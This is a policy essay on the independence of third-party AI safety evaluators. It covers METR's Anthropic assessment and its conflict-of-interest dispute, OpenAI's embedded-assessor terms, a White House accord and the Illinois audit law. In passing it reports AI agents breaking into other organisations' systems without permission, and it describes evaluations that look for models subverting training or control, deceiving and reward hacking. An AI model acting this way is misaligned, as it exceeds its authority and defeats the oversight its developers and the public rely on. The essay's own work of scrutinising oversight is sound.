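Disclosure rules can do little about evaluators' interest in future access. Almost every evaluator would like to be invited back, so readers learn nothing about a particular report when its evaluator discloses this. There is some sign that relations with developers affect how evaluators present their work. Several developers voluntarily took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In it, METR said that it stood by its conclusions but had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities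 or safety. A comparison of the companies' safety is one of the most useful things such a report could offer the public.

Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 takes 19 pages where the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors needs about one. The difference in length proves little, since AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His stronger point is that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and around a third are to the drafters' own work, which suggests that the drafters made little use of the long experience of medicine and other fields.

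### The evaluator in job talks with Anthropic

The best-documented case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which covered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned news summary, METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

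METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. The evidence left a lot of room for judgement. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

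In this assessment, METR accurately answered "No" on simultaneous employment, but the answer left out one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. According to Bak-Coleman, METR disclosed the talks in a separate section of the report, so a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them.

METR's own conflict policy sets a stricter test than that question. METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. In a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, the policy requires staff to write down every potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. Staff must then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would have "materially less trust" in the result.

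Under that test, talks about a job would matter little if the evaluator only tidied spreadsheets of headcount data, but much more if the evaluator helped choose between 1.4 and 2 as the headline figure. Timing also matters, because talks that started in the last week could hardly have influenced the interviews in September. Bak-Coleman's account covers neither the evaluator's role nor when the talks started.

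Many organisations would have required more than disclosure. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, does not invite anyone with a known conflict to assess the application concerned. A similar rule, applied from the day the job talks began, would have removed the evaluator from the project.

Doing the assessment without the evaluator would have delayed it considerably. The whole job took 2.5 people 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. If the evaluator worked on it full time, the remaining 1.5 people would have needed about 18 weeks and finished in the second half of December, after Anthropic had gone public. METR could have avoided the delay by bringing in a replacement, but only if it had somebody suitable to spare, and Gyges reports that METR has about 35 employees.

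Some measures go further than disclosure but stop short of full recusal. Open Philanthropy, the funder whose ties to Anthropic concern METR's critics, has a graded policy for its own grant investigators. An investigator with a conflict may have to disclose it to the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw completely, depending partly on how serious the conflict is and whether a reasonable substitute is available. Under a similar rule, METR's evaluator might have continued collecting data while a colleague without such ties made the final judgements.

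If a cooling-off period had barred Anthropic from hiring anyone on the team for a year after the report, the evaluator could have stayed on the project with much less to gain from pleasing the company. The other common type of cooling-off period, a ban on evaluating one's former employer, would have made no difference in this case, although a one-year ban would have kept Cunningham off the part of the *Frontier Risk Report* that dealt with OpenAI.

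Job offers also expose a weakness in the first section's inequality, which treats an evaluator as a single decision-maker. The person who gets the job gains from a lenient report, but if the leniency later comes to light, most of the damage falls on METR, which that person has by then left. METR's interest in its own reputation is therefore a poor safeguard against leniency by an employee who expects to leave, and METR has a strong reason of its own to want a cooling-off rule. The simplest version would probably be a promise by the developer not to hire from the team, because METR has little control over people who have resigned. Some good researchers, however, would refuse to join an evaluation if it ruled out their most likely next employer.

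### Ties and biased findings

Bak-Coleman, Gyges and Curi document ties between evaluators and developers, but they do not identify a case in which a tie changed a finding. The charge that these conflicts have biased results therefore remains unproven.

Some of the findings are awkward for the companies concerned. Transluce's mental health evaluation, which Hewitt co-wrote, found that GPT-4o did far worse than the newest models. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In November, alongside the main assessment, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.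 An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic is unlikely to have written either review. A critic can reply that the original drafts might have been harsher, which outsiders can't check.

Bias is especially hard to judge in the assessment that involved the job talks, because it isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have wanted. Rapid progress attracts investors, and the company was about to sell them shares. But under its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and was giving a personal opinion. An evaluator hoping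 for a job at Anthropic could have had a reason to push the estimate up or down, so even a reader who knows about the talks can't correct for them.

Redaction makes the work even harder to check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but outsiders can't redo the analysis to see whether a team without conflicts of interest would also have settled on a factor of two.

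Medical researchers can compare hundreds of drug trials to see whether company-funded trials reported more favourable results. A similar test for AI would need many evaluations by people with and without ties to AI companies, preferably of the same models and with the same access. Only a handful of evaluations have had access as deep as METR's, so for some years there will be too few to compare. Two teams working separately on the same question inside one company would be a quicker test.

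Defenders of the evaluators have a fair point that experts are scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both expertise and independence as requirements, and includes an understanding of how evaluations go wrong as part of expertise. Someone who has trained a frontier model is more likely to spot a misleading test score. In such a small community, a strict ban on anyone with past ties could mean that a developer's claims are checked by people who can't tell when they are false.

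This argument supports hiring former employees of AI companies. It is a much weaker excuse for leaving their former jobs off a checklist. It also does little to justify letting staff negotiate a job with a company while helping to assess it, since METR could ask them to wait 11 weeks.

Critics should also be careful how they treat honest disclosures. Bak-Coleman could write about the job talks because METR had published them, and Gyges also took the passage about social ties from METR. If evaluators learn that critics will treat every disclosure as proof that a developer has captured them, the less scrupulous ones will disclose less and appear less conflicted. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* sensibly states that a conflict does not necessarily imply wrongdoing, but requires people to disclose it and then eliminate or properly manage it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter similarly calls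 on evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts, but section 2.4 of AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, covers only disclosure.

Bak-Coleman writes that he is concerned about the structure rather than anyone's intentions, so the lack of proven bias doesn't resolve his objection. He adds that independence depends partly on whether the public can believe in it. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors. The comparison is a little unfair to foundations that give because they are worried about AI, but most readers of an evaluation won't know enough about the donors to make that distinction.

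Gyges suggests, mostly as a taunt, that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, but the idea is practical. METR would no longer be the only judge of which of its ties matter, and it wouldn't have to lose any researchers.

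## OpenAI's embedded assessors and who set their terms

METR could study Anthropic from the inside because the company had promised to let evaluators in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the promise in a September 2026 essay that Gyges quotes. He called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said Anthropic would start without waiting for others. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.

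Sam Altman of OpenAI called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). OpenAI had a lot of trust to regain because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it had disclosed this only after Hugging Face announced the breach.

On 22 September OpenAI published priorities and principles for outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the document's two central terms. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

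OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication and the right to request redactions.

Organising the work around claims is sensible, because an assessor can refute "our monitors cover every training run" but not "we take safety seriously". But OpenAI decides which claims to make, so a risk it never makes a claim about could fall outside every assessor's assignment.

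On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord of late September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

### What the four assessors will do

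Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, nearly four times the time METR spent on its October assessment of Anthropic. Apollo's team will look for subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's attempts to train or control it.

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on similar questions, so it knows where to look for problems, but it also has an interest in preserving that relationship.

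METR will search for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities and can sample intermediate versions of the model and read the records of its behaviour. Choosing the largest run left OpenAI little room to pick one that would make it look good. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring of its models, as it did earlier in the year.

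Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model cheats to get a high score. The review will last six weeks from early December, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and desks. The two plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027.

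Goodfire's researchers will instead study what happens inside OpenAI's models in order to monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The developers' own classification supports him. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, published a report that sorts third-party assessments by function. Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment, robustness work tests its safety claims by different methods, and supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Under this scheme, Transluce will mostly do confirmation, METR will mostly do robustness work, Apollo will do some of each, and Goodfire will do supplementation. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. OpenAI may well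 need Goodfire's help, but the public should probably count only three of the four assessors as outside checks on OpenAI's claims.

Goodfire also has business ties beyond the Anthropic investment that Bak-Coleman criticised. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may reasonably hope for another such offer.

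### OpenAI's protocols

OpenAI's protocols have six headings, starting with scoping. Transluce begins with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It also gets selected tests, many transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce can ask for more during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. This concession is valuable because OpenAI can no longer refuse a reasonable request in private.

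The second heading is a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. Keeping unreleased models on the company's own machines reduces the risk of theft. It also means assessors should probably assume OpenAI can see what they search for and infer what they suspect. Transluce can at least use some of its own tools and tests.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings, so executives can't keep an awkward result from the board. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure, and Transluce mentions no outside arbitrator in its announcement.

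The fourth heading, on talks with employees, contains the most unusual rule. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

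This rule is defensible because the engineer may be wrong, and a casual remark is poor evidence for a serious public charge. But it lets the company under assessment decide whether to confirm the remark. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but they might not learn whether it was trivial or the most important thing Apollo heard in four months.

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be brought in before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These rules would probably make an employee less comfortable taking a complaint about a manager to Apollo.

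The fifth heading covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the measures most obviously needed after METR's job-talks case. It matters a lot whether OpenAI's cooling-off periods stop it from hiring assessors. Transluce mentions no cooling-off period in its announcement, but says that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality. Screening for conflicts is useful, but it is odd to give the job to the company whose influence is the main concern. OpenAI could also use the approval process to keep out a researcher it finds troublesome.

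The last items are publication and "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a company about a weakness privately and giving it time to make repairs before publishing. This delay makes good sense for a weakness in a safeguard, but less for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because nobody can exploit that finding and the company can't repair what happened.

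Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". That phrase could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers this right essential to the pilot.

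Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that careful explanation cannot make up for. Outsiders know least about these models, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, long before release. Apollo plans a public report that covers internal deployment, so OpenAI does not seem to have imposed the same limits on every assessor.

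### The terms against the September letter

Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter had set five conditions for embedding evaluators. The table compares those conditions with the terms OpenAI and the assessors have announced.

| Condition in the letter | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Partly met | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and has Anthropic as an investor. |
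| A range of views | Partly met | OpenAI chose four organisations, whose work on alignment overlaps enough for them to contradict one another. The first phase leaves out other risks, such as biological weapons. |
| Transparency | Partly met | Apollo and Transluce can describe their terms, and Transluce can go to a board committee. The grounds for redaction are broad, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models. |
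| Protection from retaliation | Unknown | Transluce has no fee to lose, but it announced no protection from lawsuits, and OpenAI could still back out of the follow-up. |
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Not met | Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can talk to Apollo. |

The third result is the most debatable. A strict reader could mark it "not met", because the letter allows redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons.

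### Short of employee level

OpenAI's critics focused on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that this access was very narrow and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Assessors with a fixed list of documents can check what the company thought to include, but they need to read staff messages or talk freely with staff to find out what else to ask for.

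Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. The four job descriptions also leave out part of what Amodei proposed, because none of them gives an assessor the general task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Ahmad described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

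The lack of standards is a weak excuse, since the forum had published AEF-1 a year earlier and its letter in September. A gradual start is easier to defend because the assessors will handle unreleased models and commercial secrets, and a six-week trial would show whether both sides can work together before OpenAI shares more.

Anthropic offered more from the start. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, and it encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. These terms come from Anthropic's announcement, as quoted in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під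 капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

Five days after that announcement, METR published a review that it had started under older terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

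METR's position improved greatly within weeks, but it depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it. Narrow categories can also cover a lot of material, as Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's November assessment showed.

### Three dismissals

An embedded evaluator also needs employees willing to talk. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, replied in an open letter, which TechCrunch reported on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) summarises both reports and the company's response.

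OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and committed a "significant breach of trust". It said that it had investigated before dismissing them, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

The researchers deny misconduct and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. According to Koch, Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because of an OpenAI computing error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he had worked with executives and the board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

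Koch and his co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers and so are not neutral, complained that OpenAI had provided no further evidence for its charge. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the public statements. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and a company has to be able to punish real leaks. But Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident, so talking to evaluators was part of his job.

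The dismissals could discourage other employees, whichever side is right about them. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI. An engineer who doesn't know what is allowed has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. OpenAI's approved list might reassure the people on it, who know that the company wants them to talk, but it doesn't help an employee who isn't on the list and has noticed something that managers have missed.

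The forum's letter has a gap here too. The forum asks developers to let staff speak candidly, but the letter's protection from retaliation covers only evaluators. A developer could fill the gap by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for truthfully answering an embedded evaluator's questions.

### Rules that developers write for evaluators

Developers were writing their own guidance for evaluators well before the pilot. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report mostly describes what its members do or are considering, and it avoids calling any of this a standard. It also gives useful advice on method, such as having assessors who repeat a developer's tests concentrate on surprising results and scores close to a danger threshold.

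The report's position on access is nearly the opposite of the one in the evaluators' letter. It recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and says they should first show that they can protect secrets. The minimum is hard to define in advance for someone whose job is to find problems that the company has missed. The report calls for independent judgement but sets no rules on who pays, who may publish or which conflicts of interest matter. It also allows sufficiently separate internal staff to do some of the open-ended testing, which would be a first-party assessment under the ISO definitions.

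The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks a way to identify qualified assessors and lists accreditation among the things it still needs to develop.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors in November 2025. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company explained that it reviews and approves assessors' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. One excerpt calls the assessor a "Supplier" and treats both its work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another clause extends confidentiality to anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model. OpenAI offered to pay every assessor, in money or free use of its models, though some declined. It said that payment never depended on the results.

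The same document describes a good practice that other developers could copy. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do with them. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

OpenAI's playbook of 28 May 2026 is about technique. *OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers simple question-and-answer tests no longer adequate for systems such as GPT-5.5, which carry out complex tasks in many steps. Evaluators lose nothing by using that advice. It would be more worrying if a developer used its own playbook to dismiss an unwelcome result as badly measured.

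Developers have written most about security and method, because they fear careless evaluators. Evaluators are more worried about interference from developers and have written most about control and disclosure. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to addressing both sides' concerns. It builds evaluations around verifying or refuting the developer's own safety claims, much as OpenAI proposed, but requires public reports.

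OpenAI's 2026 pilot gives evaluators more freedom to publish than the terms in its 2025 excerpts did. The terms used to be confidential, but Apollo and Transluce can now publish theirs. OpenAI also used to require its written approval before publication, whereas Transluce now has editorial control, subject to redactions. However, Transluce still cannot report on internal-only models, which continues the old rule on unreleased models.

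### Bargaining one by one

Two months after the AI Evaluator Forum published its letter, Transluce, which chairs the forum, accepted terms that fall short of the letter's conditions. METR, another member, agreed to take part in the same programme. Both decisions are easy to defend, because the public will learn more if evaluators spend six weeks inside OpenAI with limited access than if they stay outside. But OpenAI now knows that evaluators will take part even when its terms don't meet the letter's conditions.

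The difficulty is one of trust among evaluators, and some invented numbers make it clearer. Suppose a developer makes four evaluators the same limited offer, which each values at 60. The access described in the letter would be worth 100. The developer will improve its offer only if all four refuse, and an evaluator that refuses while another accepts gets nothing. Let *r* be the chance that any one of the others refuses, independently of the rest. Refusing is then worth 100 × *r*³ on average, so it is the better choice only if

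100 × *r*³ > 60,

which requires *r* to be above about 84%. If each evaluator is 80% sure of each of the others, refusing is worth only 51, and all four accept an offer that they all dislike. With ten evaluators the required confidence rises to about 94%.

Real negotiations are more favourable to evaluators in one respect. Developers want respected evaluators, and few organisations could replace METR, so it could probably get better terms by itself. Smaller evaluators have much less leverage, and developers can also look outside the specialist non-profits. Anthropic, for instance, is working with the consulting firm Accenture as well as with METR and SecureBio.

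So far the forum's members share a position on disclosure but not on access. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, but an evaluator can do that even if its access was poor. Like Transluce's contract template, published conditions at least give the next evaluator a precedent to cite.

A forum that wanted to go further could start with a short list of terms that its members would refuse to work without. Good candidates are the right to describe one's own conditions, since Apollo and Transluce have both obtained it from OpenAI, and a ban on vetoes, now that Anthropic has given up its own. The forum would need legal advice first, because competition law in many countries restricts agreements among competitors to refuse work. It could also ask developers to promise that they will offer all evaluators any better term they give one, which would let smaller evaluators benefit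 from METR's bargaining power.

Transluce's next negotiation with OpenAI will show how much leverage evaluators have gained. The two have not settled the details of the 2027 assessment, and when they negotiate them, Transluce will have six weeks of experience and a public list of anything OpenAI refused.

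## Outside auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

OpenAI presented its pilot as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Some of these companies needed to reassure the public. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

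The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as deliberately light-touch and said that Washington had formally chosen to let the industry regulate itself. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

### Four layers of control

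The accord takes up about a page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers that each company promises to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
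2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer has a weakness in its wording, because the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company plans to check a random 1% of what its AI agents do, and does so, an honest auditor would have to report that the control is operating as intended. The auditor's task under the accord doesn't include judging whether 1% is enough.

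The accord originally had no deadlines. The administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes them from the White House statement. (The December list names SpaceX, whereas Elon Musk had signed the accord for xAI.) By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

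The companies may therefore hire their auditors a month before there are any standards to audit against. An auditor hired that early could helpfully point out gaps in the draft standards, but it would later be judging rules it had helped write.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. In the September text, the auditor assesses the company's controls. In the December statement, the companies hire the auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models. An accounting firm could assess controls and METR could test models, but few organisations could do both well.

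Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, pointed out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor had not yet started work.

### Gaps in the accord

The accord sets no competence test for auditors and does not define "independent". As written, it would allow the auditor to be a specialist non-profit or a consultancy that earns most of its income from the company it audits.

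The companies agreed to meet regularly to draw up safety standards and best practices, so the audit criteria will probably come from the developers themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum, a developers' association, recommended giving outside assessors only the minimum information they need.

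The auditor reports to the board committee. The public has no right to see the report or a summary of it, although the signatories expect the four layers to give "the public confidence" in the technology. If the report finds a problem, the committee must make sure that the company fixes it, but the finding doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release, tell the government or inform customers. There is no penalty for ignoring the report.

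The deadlines still give the six companies a real incentive to hire an auditor. From 1 January 2027, any journalist can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will look foolish. But the incentive to choose a strict auditor is weak.

### The audit firms' case for rules

The audit industry has made some of the loudest complaints about these gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could satisfy the accord with assessments that differ enormously in rigour. She gave the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on those controls. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

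Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, defined criteria and independent checks on the quality of the work. She sees accreditation, where appropriate, as another way to establish competence. She also concedes that firms like hers can't do everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers think, while assurance firms know how to examine internal controls and evidence, and neither skill automatically qualifies someone for the other job.

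A-LIGN made a similar plea in *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary associated with Patrick Sullivan, A-LIGN's vice president of strategy and innovation. The commentary argues that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom competitors could otherwise undercut by doing less.

The price estimates from Brundage and colleagues illustrate the second half of that argument. They put a level 1 audit, in which the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, at $300,000 and a level 2 audit at $1 million or more. Either would do equally well under the accord. A developer that chooses level 2 pays at least $700,000 extra for credibility, which it gets only if outsiders can tell the two audits apart. If they can't, the cheaper auditor will win most of the work.

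Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, as the note above Desai's article discloses, and A-LIGN sells audits against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Rules requiring formal accreditation would suit these firms much better than METR or Apollo Research, which know far more about frontier models but developed outside the audit profession. The firms are right that the accord does not define an auditor, as anyone can check by reading it, but their preferred remedy deserves more suspicion.

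### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. California and New York already had laws on frontier developers' safety and transparency, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require an annual independent audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

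Here is how the accord and the act compare on the five questions from the first section:

| Question | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | The companies, at regular meetings | The legislature, but each developer writes its own safety framework |
| Who may practise? | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | Any competent third party without a financial interest in the developer |
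| Who checks the auditor's work? | Nobody, beyond a board committee that receives the reports | Nobody has a duty to, but the state and the public see redacted reports |
| Who can punish? | Nobody | The attorney general can seek fines for violations |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer |

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a large frontier developer as a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

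Each such developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Transluce's work on how chatbots treat people in a mental health crisis would therefore fall largely outside the audit.

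The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of its weights and the risks of using it inside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these requirements and with related duties to publish information. But the developer picks the thresholds. Suppose a framework promises an expert review before the release of any model that scores above 80% on a virology test. If the developer skips that review and releases a model that scored 85%, the auditor has to report it. The auditor has no clear standard, however, for calling the 80% threshold a violation if the developer should have set it at 60%.

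The act reduces this problem a little by requiring auditors to assess the developer's internal controls in detail as well as judge its compliance. An auditor with some courage could use that assessment to describe a control that works as planned but is still too weak.

### Independence and competence

To keep auditors independent, the act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The report must also list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have.

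Applied to the earlier dispute, these rules would bar Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor while Anthropic held shares in Goodfire. OpenAI could probably hire Goodfire, because the rule covers interests between a developer and its auditor but not a rival developer's stake in the auditor. The METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic could have stayed on the team if the report had disclosed the talks as a conflict. The act has no cooling-off period.

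The act's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest", so lawyers will argue about what it means. It plainly covers shares, but it's much less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract, as in Desai's example of a firm that audits controls it designed. If it doesn't cover such contracts, nothing else in the audit provisions stops the developer from hiring that firm.

The developer must hire an auditor every year, so it can replace one it is unhappy with. The rule on fees does not prevent this.

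The competence test is looser. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A general audit firm could meet it by bringing in a few specialists. The audit must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accounting has an established set of generally accepted standards for auditing financial statements, but frontier AI has no equivalent, so in 2028 the auditors will have to decide for themselves what is generally accepted.

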